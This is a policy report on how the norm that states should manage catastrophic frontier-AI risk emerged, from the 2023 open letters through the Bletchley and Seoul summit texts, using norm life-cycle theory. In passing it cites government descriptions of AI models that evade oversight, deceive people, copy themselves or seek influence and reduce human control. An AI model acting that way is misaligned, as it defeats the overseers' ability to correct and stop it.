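# The norm that states should manage catastrophic risks from frontier AI, from the 2023 open letters to the summits of 2023 to 2026

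## What is the norm, and what stages does a norm pass through?

Political scientists call a shared standard of appropriate behaviour a norm. The frontier risk norm, as this report calls it, is that states should manage catastrophic risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China. Governments held four international summits on AI between 2023 and 2026. At the first two, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, nearly thirty countries agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and that states have a part in preventing it. That agreement was at least the beginning of the norm. At the two later summits, in Paris and New Delhi, governments gave most of their attention to investment, adoption and access.

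Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and governments have been fairly specific about how AI might cause it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union wrote that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Six months later, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers described models that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The second danger is usually called loss of control, which means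 that an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot reliably stop or correct it.

Agreement on this list was never complete. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that the sharpest dispute at and after Bletchley was whether attention to frontier models came at the expense of harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. In a speech the week of the summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an older man off his healthcare plan is not "existential for him". Delegates thought the systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control and worried mainly about models that did not yet exist.

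### Three claims in one norm

The sentence "states should manage catastrophic risks from frontier AI" contains three claims: the risk is real, states and not only companies have a duty to manage it, and states should do so together.

Governments have said a good deal about the duties of companies, which makes the duty of states easy to overlook. At Bletchley they placed "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, but they also promised to build risk-based policies of their own. The Seoul ministers were more direct about the role of states, recognizing "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their jurisdictions.

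Some months before the first summit, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave two reasons for states to act together. The effects of AI cross borders, and the firms that develop it can operate in several jurisdictions at once. They added that a state with looser rules may gain a competitive edge, so each government has a reason to regulate less than it would if the others were bound too. Even if it accepts the danger, a government that hosts the leading developers might answer that it can supervise them alone and that joint rules would only slow its own companies.

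Each claim depends on the one before it, but a government can accept one and reject the next. A government that denies the risk has nothing to manage, and one that leaves the risk to companies has no policy to coordinate. But a government can believe in the danger and trust developers to deal with it, or regulate at home and refuse joint commitments abroad. China's conduct in 2024 was close to the second case. China had taken part in the Bletchley summit, but MLex (2024) reported that at Seoul it attended the ministerial meetings and was not part of the agreements. Its absence from one statement is weak evidence that it refused to cooperate, since it had accepted the general case for cooperation half a year earlier. But its absence shows that a state can acknowledge the risk and still stay out of a particular joint project.

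The countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026), including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, called for further international cooperation on AI. On safety, they recognized the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" alongside "appropriate policy frameworks", but they named no catastrophic risk. Measuring the frontier risk norm by states' willingness to sign AI declarations together would therefore overstate its strength in 2026.

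### The norm life cycle

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how norms grow. It defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", and in this report that identity is being a state. Norms differ from other rules in their "oughtness", which means that others approve of those who keep them and disapprove of those who break them. In this account, a successful norm passes through three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization, with a tipping point between the first two. Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth (2023) place this life cycle among the initial models of the 1990s, and research has since moved beyond those models. The life cycle mainly describes how norms rise, and most theories of how they weaken came later.

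In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs campaign for others to accept a new norm. They can be people, groups or governments, and their motives are empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. A standard example is Henry Dunant, who helped found the Red Cross after what he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859. Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, and much of that is finding the right words for a problem. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they called the practice mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from, either one they set up or an existing one such as the United Nations. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that in most cases, though not in that of women's suffrage, governments must write the norm into international rules and organizations before it can tip, because this settles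 what the norm is and what counts as breaking it.

After the tipping point, many states adopt the norm quickly in a cascade, often without pressure from their own citizens. The main actors at this stage are states that have already adopted the norm, international organizations and campaign networks. They socialize other states through diplomatic praise and censure, sometimes backed by sanctions or incentives. States give way for three reasons. They want legitimacy, partly because citizens judge their own government by what other countries think of it. They want to conform to show that they belong. Their leaders also want others to think well of them, and to think well of themselves. Women's suffrage shows how much the pace can change. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty states to give women the vote, and none did so without strong pressure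 from suffrage organizations at home. In the twenty years after 1930, some 48 more followed, including countries with no such pressure.

Internalization is the last stage. People take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as few now debate whether women should vote. Lawyers, officials and other professionals sustain the norm at this stage, because their training instills certain values and they then staff the agencies that make policy. People comply out of habit, and their motives hardly matter because nobody seriously considers whether to comply.

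A norm may not get this far. Many campaigners for women's suffrage also campaigned for temperance, but the temperance norm never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink review several explanations for why some norms succeed and others fail. Clear and specific norms seem to do better than vague ones, and so do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short. The frontier risk norm starts at a disadvantage on both counts. "Manage" can mean almost anything from a licensing law to a working group, and the catastrophe has not happened, so campaigners have no victims to point to.

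### Tipping points and the landmine ban

Finnemore and Sikkink offer, as a tentative hypothesis, the rule of thumb that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. In 1930, for example, twenty states had women's suffrage, about a third of the states then in existence. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have no theoretical account of why norms tip at all. The threshold is also only a minimum, so a norm that a third of states have adopted may still never tip.

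It matters which states adopt a norm, as well as how many. A state is critical if the norm's aim is compromised without it, and which states are critical varies by issue. A state may also be critical because of its moral standing.

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines illustrates both ideas. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that by the mid-1990s the usual negotiations at the United Nations had produced only modest limits on mines, because every state had to agree and the heaviest users would not accept stricter ones. The norm entrepreneurs were the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of civil society groups, and the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy. In October 1996 Axworthy hosted a conference of 50 states and ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban.

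By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported the ban. France and Britain joined them in mid-1997, and their support was critical because both produced mines. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela carried moral weight, particularly with other African states. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states ratified it that month, but these were signatures, and most ratifications came later. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

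The United States first supported the idea of a ban and then refused to sign. China and Russia stayed out too, but the norm still cascaded. According to Global Rift, even the major holdouts largely avoided using the weapon for years.

The frontier risk norm depends more on the great powers than the landmine norm does. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever the United States decides, but a country with no frontier developers contributes much less by promising to manage them and remains exposed to models built elsewhere. Tallberg and colleagues describe AI development as the work of a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe. The United States and China are both critical states, meaning that the norm could not achieve its aim without either of them. Many other signatories could not easily make up for the loss of one.

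Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. The treaty still has 162 members, but a cascade evidently does not make a norm permanent, even when the norm has been backed for a quarter of a century by binding law, which the summit declarations on AI lack.

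### What counts as evidence of a norm

Researchers can observe what states declare, how states justify departures from a norm, what they build and what they do, but not the norm itself.

Declarations are the easiest to find and to make, since a minister can sign a non-binding text without spending money or changing a law. The wording still matters, because others can later hold the government to it and because officials negotiate over which words to add or remove.

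The justifications states give are often better evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which explained at length why it had to go on using mines in South Korea. Without a norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. The five European states that left the mine ban treaty similarly pleaded special circumstances, citing Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When a state departs from a norm and offers no excuse, that is much stronger evidence that the norm has lost its influence. Silence is harder to interpret, because states don't talk about a norm when they have fully internalized it or when they have forgotten it. Full internalization is hardly plausible for a norm as new as the one on frontier AI.

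Founding an institution takes more commitment than making a statement. After the Bletchley summit, several governments founded safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK government noted that by the time of the Seoul summit, the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed Britain in setting one up. An institute has staff and a budget, and it can outlast the minister who founded it. But a new government can keep the institute and change its job, so its survival alone is weak evidence that the government is still working on catastrophic risk.

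Conduct comes last because it is the easiest to misread. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate the existence of a norm from changes in behaviour. If good behaviour were the proof that a norm exists, the norm could not explain that behaviour. A government might test frontier models because it accepts a duty to prevent catastrophe, or because its armed forces want to know what the models can do. The tests would look much the same, and only the reasons officials give, to each other and to the public, would help to distinguish the motives.

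These kinds of evidence can help show whether a norm that states once accepted has been reversed, become dormant or narrowed. A norm is reversed when those states come to deny that it is valid or adopt the opposite norm. It is dormant when they stop invoking it without denying it, and enough of its language and institutions survive for them to take it up again. It has narrowed when they keep part of it and drop the rest, for example if they keep misuse by outsiders on the agenda but not loss of control.

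Most of the public record comes from the summit series, which will continue in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 with a fifth meeting, as announced in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The first four were:

- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, South Korea
- 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris, France
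- 16–20 February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, India (dates as scheduled in January)

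## How did warnings of AI catastrophe reach governments in 2023?

Before 2023, governments had mostly set aside warnings that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and decided that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane". The next year Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked at the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy immediately followed. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government still considered it "premature" to regulate foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety.

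Warnings of AI catastrophe reached governments in 2023 partly because ChatGPT had drawn public attention to AI. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, most of whom had never directly used an advanced AI model. People who had worried about such models for a decade suddenly had an audience. That spring, two American non-profits published open letters about these risks, and the heads of three leading laboratories raised the same concerns with British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in person.

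### The pause letter

In March, the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Other AI research could continue.

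The institute wrote that governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a six-month pause. It also wanted policymakers to set up AI regulators, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and make developers liable for harm. It called for watermarking, auditing and certification, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption it expected. The pause got more attention, but these other measures would have given states far more to do, and for much longer.

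Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed, as did Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor and entrepreneur who soon took a government job. The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures, but that total is at best a rough measure of support. The letter leaked before its release date and pranksters added false names, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that month, though it said it had since verified the most prominent signatories. It also conceded that some genuine signatories did not fully agree with the text.

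Silicon Valley ignored the request, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted. Governments did not impose a moratorium either.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, as well as Bill Gates, a US congressman and several professors at Chinese universities. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

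For those three, signing the pause letter would in effect have meant agreeing to stop their companies' most important work. The May statement committed them to nothing, because it contained no policy, deadline or indication of who should act. People who favoured a pause, licensing or only more research could all sign it. Russell and Mostaque signed both texts.

The organizers kept the statement short on purpose. They explained on their website that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, they said they hoped to bring the subject into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme. A text that more people could sign served that goal better. DW's *Top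 AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war still suggested that AI was a responsibility of states, although the wording proposed no law. Governments handle both of those risks, and hardly anyone would leave either to private companies. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, said explicitly that the risk would "require global action", with the same level of effort that countries had put into preventing nuclear war.

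The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously. They are much weaker evidence that the signatories thought states had a duty to manage it, and weaker still that they thought states should manage it together.

### From the letters to a summit

The pause letter reached the British Parliament quickly. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited it in a debate on a data protection bill and argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the government's plans as "toothless exhortation" in the House of Lords.

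The more important step was probably private. In May, according to Ritchie and colleagues, the three chief executives who signed the extinction statement met Sunak, discussed how severe the risk to humanity was, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. In June he announced a summit for that autumn at Bletchley Park, saying he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

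Sunak also repurposed money he had already committed. Earlier in the year his government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to build Britain's own AI capabilities and speed up adoption, though safety was already among its aims. After the summit announcement it turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth in charge. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and had written of the competition to build human-level AI that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". The government later renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it became the first safety institute. Hogarth's appointment is the easiest link between the letters and the state to document, because it put a signatory in charge of a public body with a large budget within months.

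The letters' influence on the summit itself is harder to judge, because British politicians had other reasons to want one. The Lords committee that played down superintelligence in 2018 had also proposed a global summit on the ethics of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. Sunak had close connections in Silicon Valley, and his country had a stagnant economy and had been looking for a role in technology since leaving the European Union. The campaigners seem to have supplied the subject and the urgency for a summit that British politicians already wanted to host.

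Existing forums were not well suited to discussing catastrophic risks from AI. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had opened its own AI talks, the Hiroshima process, in May 2023. CSIS notes that British officials acknowledged these and other international talks, but that the talks either dealt mainly with other matters or involved largely advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley belonged to none of these forums, including Indonesia, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and China, a critical state for any summit on catastrophic risk.

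The US government responded to the concern by securing voluntary commitments from companies before it issued rules. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to test new models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their model files from theft. At the end of October the G7 issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, which were also voluntary. Governments and companies had thus accepted that the risk was worth managing, with companies expected to do most of the work. An executive order that Biden signed just before the Bletchley summit went further and required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests.

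Researchers and companies settled on the word "frontier" for the most capable models. The term suited the British government, which wanted both safety and growth. Training these models takes enormous computing power, so advocates of "frontier AI regulation" argued that governments could restrict a handful of models and leave most AI companies alone. Sunak did not impose even these limited restrictions in Britain. In a speech shortly before the summit, he said that developers should not be "marking their own homework" but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He treated the warnings as a reason to test models and convene other countries, and put off deciding whether to legislate.

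### The norm entrepreneurs and their interests

The norm entrepreneurs of 2023 worked from several platforms. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety could collect signatures and attract journalists. Scientists contributed their authority, and Hinton had just left Google to speak freely. The laboratories had access to heads of government, which the non-profits lacked. Sunak then became a norm entrepreneur himself, using the taskforce and the summit as his platforms.

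In 2023, AI developers were among those campaigning about the dangers of their own product, whereas civil society groups and a foreign minister did most of the persuading in the landmine campaign. Commercial interest does not fit easily among the motives that Finnemore and Sikkink give for norm entrepreneurs.

Rules on frontier models could help or hurt the leading laboratories commercially. Complying would take money and time, but the rules would also burden any rival trying to catch up, and a company that helps design them can make them fit its own practices. Ritchie and colleagues report that critics of frontier regulation feared it would centralize power. In 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with the stated aim of advancing safety research.

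Meta's position lends some support to the suspicion. It was the large developer best known for releasing its models for anyone to download, and its executives did not sign the extinction statement, though executives at Microsoft and Google did. CSIS reports that delegates at Bletchley were sceptical of open models, and that the scepticism "seems almost entirely aimed at" Meta's Llama 2. The companies that helped to bring the issue to governments sold access to closed models. That doesn't prove they were insincere, since a model that anyone can download cannot be recalled. It does mean that supporting the norm had required little sacrifice from them by the end of 2023. They did not sign the pause letter, which would have required a good deal more.

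Some who signed the pause letter had commercial interests too. A halt on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have constrained OpenAI sooner than Stability AI.

### The present-harms objection

The pause letter's first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, the four researchers publicly rejected the letter. They argued that the harms of AI come from what companies already deploying it choose to do, such as exploiting workers and taking data without consent. They also argued that talk of powerful future minds makes the technology look more impressive and its owners less responsible. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency and on holding those companies accountable.

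Critics raised this objection again at the Bletchley summit. Civil rights groups and trade unions feared that policymakers were abandoning their causes, according to CSIS, and many in civil society described the summit's narrow agenda as a corporate takeover of AI safety. Most of the organizations that had come to Britain for the summit were not invited and met separately at the British Library. Authors and artists had their own complaint, that companies had trained models on their work without permission, which they almost universally called theft.

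In the May press release, Hendrycks answered the point about attention by writing that governments and industry should deal with immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use, and "also seriously confront" the possibility that future systems could threaten human existence. Few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, he wrote, and it was better to build institutions before they were needed. The pause letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organization, published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address present harms and emerging threats.

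American policy that autumn partly supports Hendrycks. Biden's executive order covered discrimination, privacy and AI's effects on workers as well as tests of frontier models, which shows that a government could address current harms and catastrophic risks together. The complaint about corporate influence is harder to dismiss. The chief executives had proposed a summit to the prime minister in person, while most of the groups that spoke for people already affected by AI could not attend it.

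The two camps have since moved somewhat closer together. Kate Crawford, a prominent scholar of AI's social harms, signed the 2025 call for red lines, which covers mass surveillance and child safety as well as catastrophe.

### What the campaigners have asked of states since

Campaigners have demanded more of states since 2023. The pause letter treated a government moratorium as a fallback and asked mostly for domestic institutions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which three research and advocacy organizations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The agreement would ban certain uses of AI, such as giving it authority over nuclear launches, and certain behaviours by AI systems. The campaign left the exact prohibitions to scientists and diplomats. It also wanted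 governments to build on and enforce companies' existing voluntary promises.

The signatories had also changed. According to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 70 organizations and 200 people, including nine former heads of state or ministers, had signed at the launch. The totals have since passed 90 organizations and 300 people. The published list includes staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the chief executives who endorsed the 2023 statement.

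A month later the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. AFP counted more than 700 signatories on the first day, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon (*Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025). The institute's website now lists 134,015. Russell, who signed, said this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. But it had no time limit, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 was to last at least six months.

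The institute appealed to public opinion as well as expert authority. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a US poll that the institute released with the statement. About 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The poll deserves some caution because it is a campaigning organization's own, but the breadth of the coalition is harder to discount. The following March, unions of teachers, actors and other workers endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did Christian groups and AI safety campaigners.

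In September 2026 the campaigners' demands became more specific. Two of the three organizers of the red lines call joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The statement asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely, to give an independent authority the power to enforce safety requirements, including on models that companies use only internally, and to prepare ways of shutting systems down in a crisis. It also asked governments to open negotiations "now", so the talks that the red lines call required had evidently not begun three months before its deadline.

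In the same week, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asked governments directly for a ban. In October, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists from 34 countries in signing a letter that called for an international body. The body would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) reports that the signatories thought voluntary commitments were not enough. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, did not sign and blamed the recent incidents on poor engineering.

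*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized, was the exception to this trend. It came out on 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and asks nothing of governments. The center accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'*. It also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter.

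As in May 2023, leaving out policy attracted a wide range of signatories, from supporters of building AI as fast as possible to people who want to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the center's 2023 statement, and its organizers counted the laboratories' support as a success. Three and a half years later, the center was campaigning against one of those laboratories, partly because of what the laboratory had told legislators.

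## What did states accept at Bletchley Park and Seoul?

Governments agreed on four main texts at the first two summits, none of them legally binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, classes the summit declarations as soft law, meaning commitments that no court enforces. Soft law can still establish a norm, but that depends a good deal on the wording.

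At each summit, nearly thirty countries agreed on one text and a group of ten agreed on another. The European Union joined both. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes these as twin tracks, a large one that included China and a small one for allies of the United States.

| Text | Date | Agreed by | What states took on themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China | To build "respective risk-based policies" |
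| Bletchley safety testing statement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and leading developers | To see that outsiders test models developed in their countries |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | To support safety institutes and risk-based frameworks |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To "establish frameworks for managing risks" |

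### Catastrophic harm in the Bletchley Declaration

The Declaration opens with the benefits of AI for health, education and science. It then lists familiar problems, including bias, privacy and deceptive content, and calls them all "critically important". Frontier AI first appears in the fourth paragraph, which defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", together with narrower systems that have comparable harmful capabilities.

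In the text that the UK government published, the signatories wrote that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but they attached no probability or date to this. They wrote that substantial risks "may arise" from misuse or from problems of control, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They justified concern about harms that nobody had yet seen by saying that people did not fully understand what these models could do and so could hardly predict it. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence does not justify waiting. But the signatories used "especially urgent" to describe the need to deepen their understanding of the risks and of possible responses, and did not say that the responses themselves were urgent.

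Officials adjusted the language of an earlier draft. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, quoted a version dated 16 October that British officials had circulated to the countries attending. That draft already included the phrase "even catastrophic, harm", but it attributed the harm to the models' "most dangerous capabilities", which the final text changed to "most significant capabilities". The final text also dropped the word "dangerous" from the other passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted.

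Officials changed the passage on control more substantially. In the draft, the most significant risks included systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text mentions only "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Readers who already knew the debate would recognize this as loss of control, but others might think it meant a software fault. It is unclear which governments wanted the change. The British press release on the Declaration still described capabilities as "potentially dangerous", so the host, at least, did not object to the word.

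The Declaration's main contribution to the norm is that the word "catastrophic" stayed in the text through the negotiations, and both China and the United States accepted it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a memo drafted before the Paris summit, describes the Declaration as the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Michael Frank wrote in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that China's participation gave it and other countries "a common language" for discussing shared interests.

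### What the Bletchley signatories promised to do

The signatories resolved to strengthen their cooperation to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. "As appropriate" applies only to "act," and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. The signatories also said they would work through existing international bodies and future summits, so they created no organization to judge whether anyone had acted. On the opening day, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had called for an international AI organization under the United Nations, according to Frank, but the Declaration does not propose one.

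The signatories' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the international report that Yoshua Bengio chaired, and to build "respective risk-based policies" to keep frontier AI safe. Under this wording, each government writes its own policy, and they added that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

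A government could have kept this promise by requiring a licence for every frontier model or by publishing a page of voluntary guidance. Only a government with no policy at all would clearly have broken it. That is a serious weakness in a norm, because other states can censure a government only if they can tell when it has fallen short. Still, the clause commits governments to having policies whose purpose is safety, so a state that left the whole matter to its companies would not have met it.

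The signatories were more emphatic about companies. They wrote that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes this as giving developers the primary responsibility. That goes a little too far, since the signatories did not rank developers above governments and wrote in the previous paragraph that nations, companies, civil society and academia all had a role. They also made few demands of developers. They encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities, as far as the context allowed, but did not ask them to hand models over to anyone for testing.

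The UK government claimed more for the result in its press release than it did to Parliament. The press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), announced that countries had agreed on the urgent need to "understand and collectively manage" the risks. The word "manage" does not occur in the Declaration. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, a minister described an "initial, mutual understanding" of frontier AI and its risks and a commitment to work further on a shared scientific view. This wording is closer to what the countries had agreed. In the press release, France's presidency welcomed joint work to "analyse, understand and respond to" the risks, which is also close to the Declaration's text.

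Journalists were cautious about the result. Meyer (2023) headlined his article *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that people variously called the event a wasted opportunity, a tentative step or a historic milestone. One policymaker who followed the various AI talks told Frank that binding international rules were unlikely any time soon. The policymaker thought the G7's code of conduct, issued the same week, was meant to establish basic principles among allies first and then draw in other countries. The Bletchley Declaration instead included a rival from the start and committed its signatories to less.

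### Government testing, agreed without China

On the second day, a smaller group of countries and companies discussed who should test frontier models. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. The UK government published the outcome as a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), which records what the participants "recognised" and "acknowledged". This makes it less formal than the Declaration, but it covers the duties of governments in more detail.

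Governments accepted "a responsibility for the overall framework for AI in their countries" and an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed there. Testers should look for harmful capabilities both before and after release, especially those relevant to national security or public safety. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results with countries where a company would deploy the model. Developers remained responsible for designing and running their own safety tests.

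This arrangement gives most of the work to the few states that host frontier developers, which suits a norm that depends on those states. It also makes other countries rely on them. A country that only uses a model would learn the test results only where the host country judged that "sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". Other commitments had similar qualifiers, with governments investing "depending on their circumstances" and acting within local law. The participants did not say what should happen to a model that did badly in a test, or that any government could stop a release.

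The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. That description seems fair, since the Declaration had asked governments to have policies of some kind, while in this agreement ten governments accepted a role in checking particular products.

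The same press release collected reactions from the participants. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, said that "governments have an obligation to ensure that AI is deployed safely". None of the four texts states this duty as plainly. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments were good but would not be meaningful without more accountability. Germany was more reserved, writing that it was "interestedly taking notice" of the British safety institute and looked forward to exploring ways to cooperate.

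People outside government gave the testing plan qualified praise. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank whose staff had advised Britain before the summit, had argued for an international commitment to test sophisticated models before release. Afterwards it noted that governments still had to create the "tripwires" that would subject certain models to closer scrutiny and constraints. Perrigo (2023) observed in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that Sunak had given few details of how governments would get early access. In Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the table, welcomed the testing but warned against further entrenching "a handful of private actors". Chris Meserole, who ran the developers' industry body, wanted clear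 standards and best practices to follow.

Some participants had wanted a good deal more. UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists ideas that they discussed and left for later summits:

- Several participants thought that governments would eventually have to put the voluntary commitments on a legal footing.
- Someone suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model to be dangerous until its developer proved it safe.
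- Another proposal was for governments to test models during training, well before release.
- AI in critical infrastructure might need "an infallible off-switch".

Officials did not record who made these suggestions, but the list shows that governments knew what a stronger duty would look like and chose not to write one down. The summary is also more direct than the Declaration about loss of control, which it includes among the "particularly pressing" potential harms. But the summary was the chair's account of a discussion, and other governments had not negotiated its wording.

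### What China accepted, and what it was not offered

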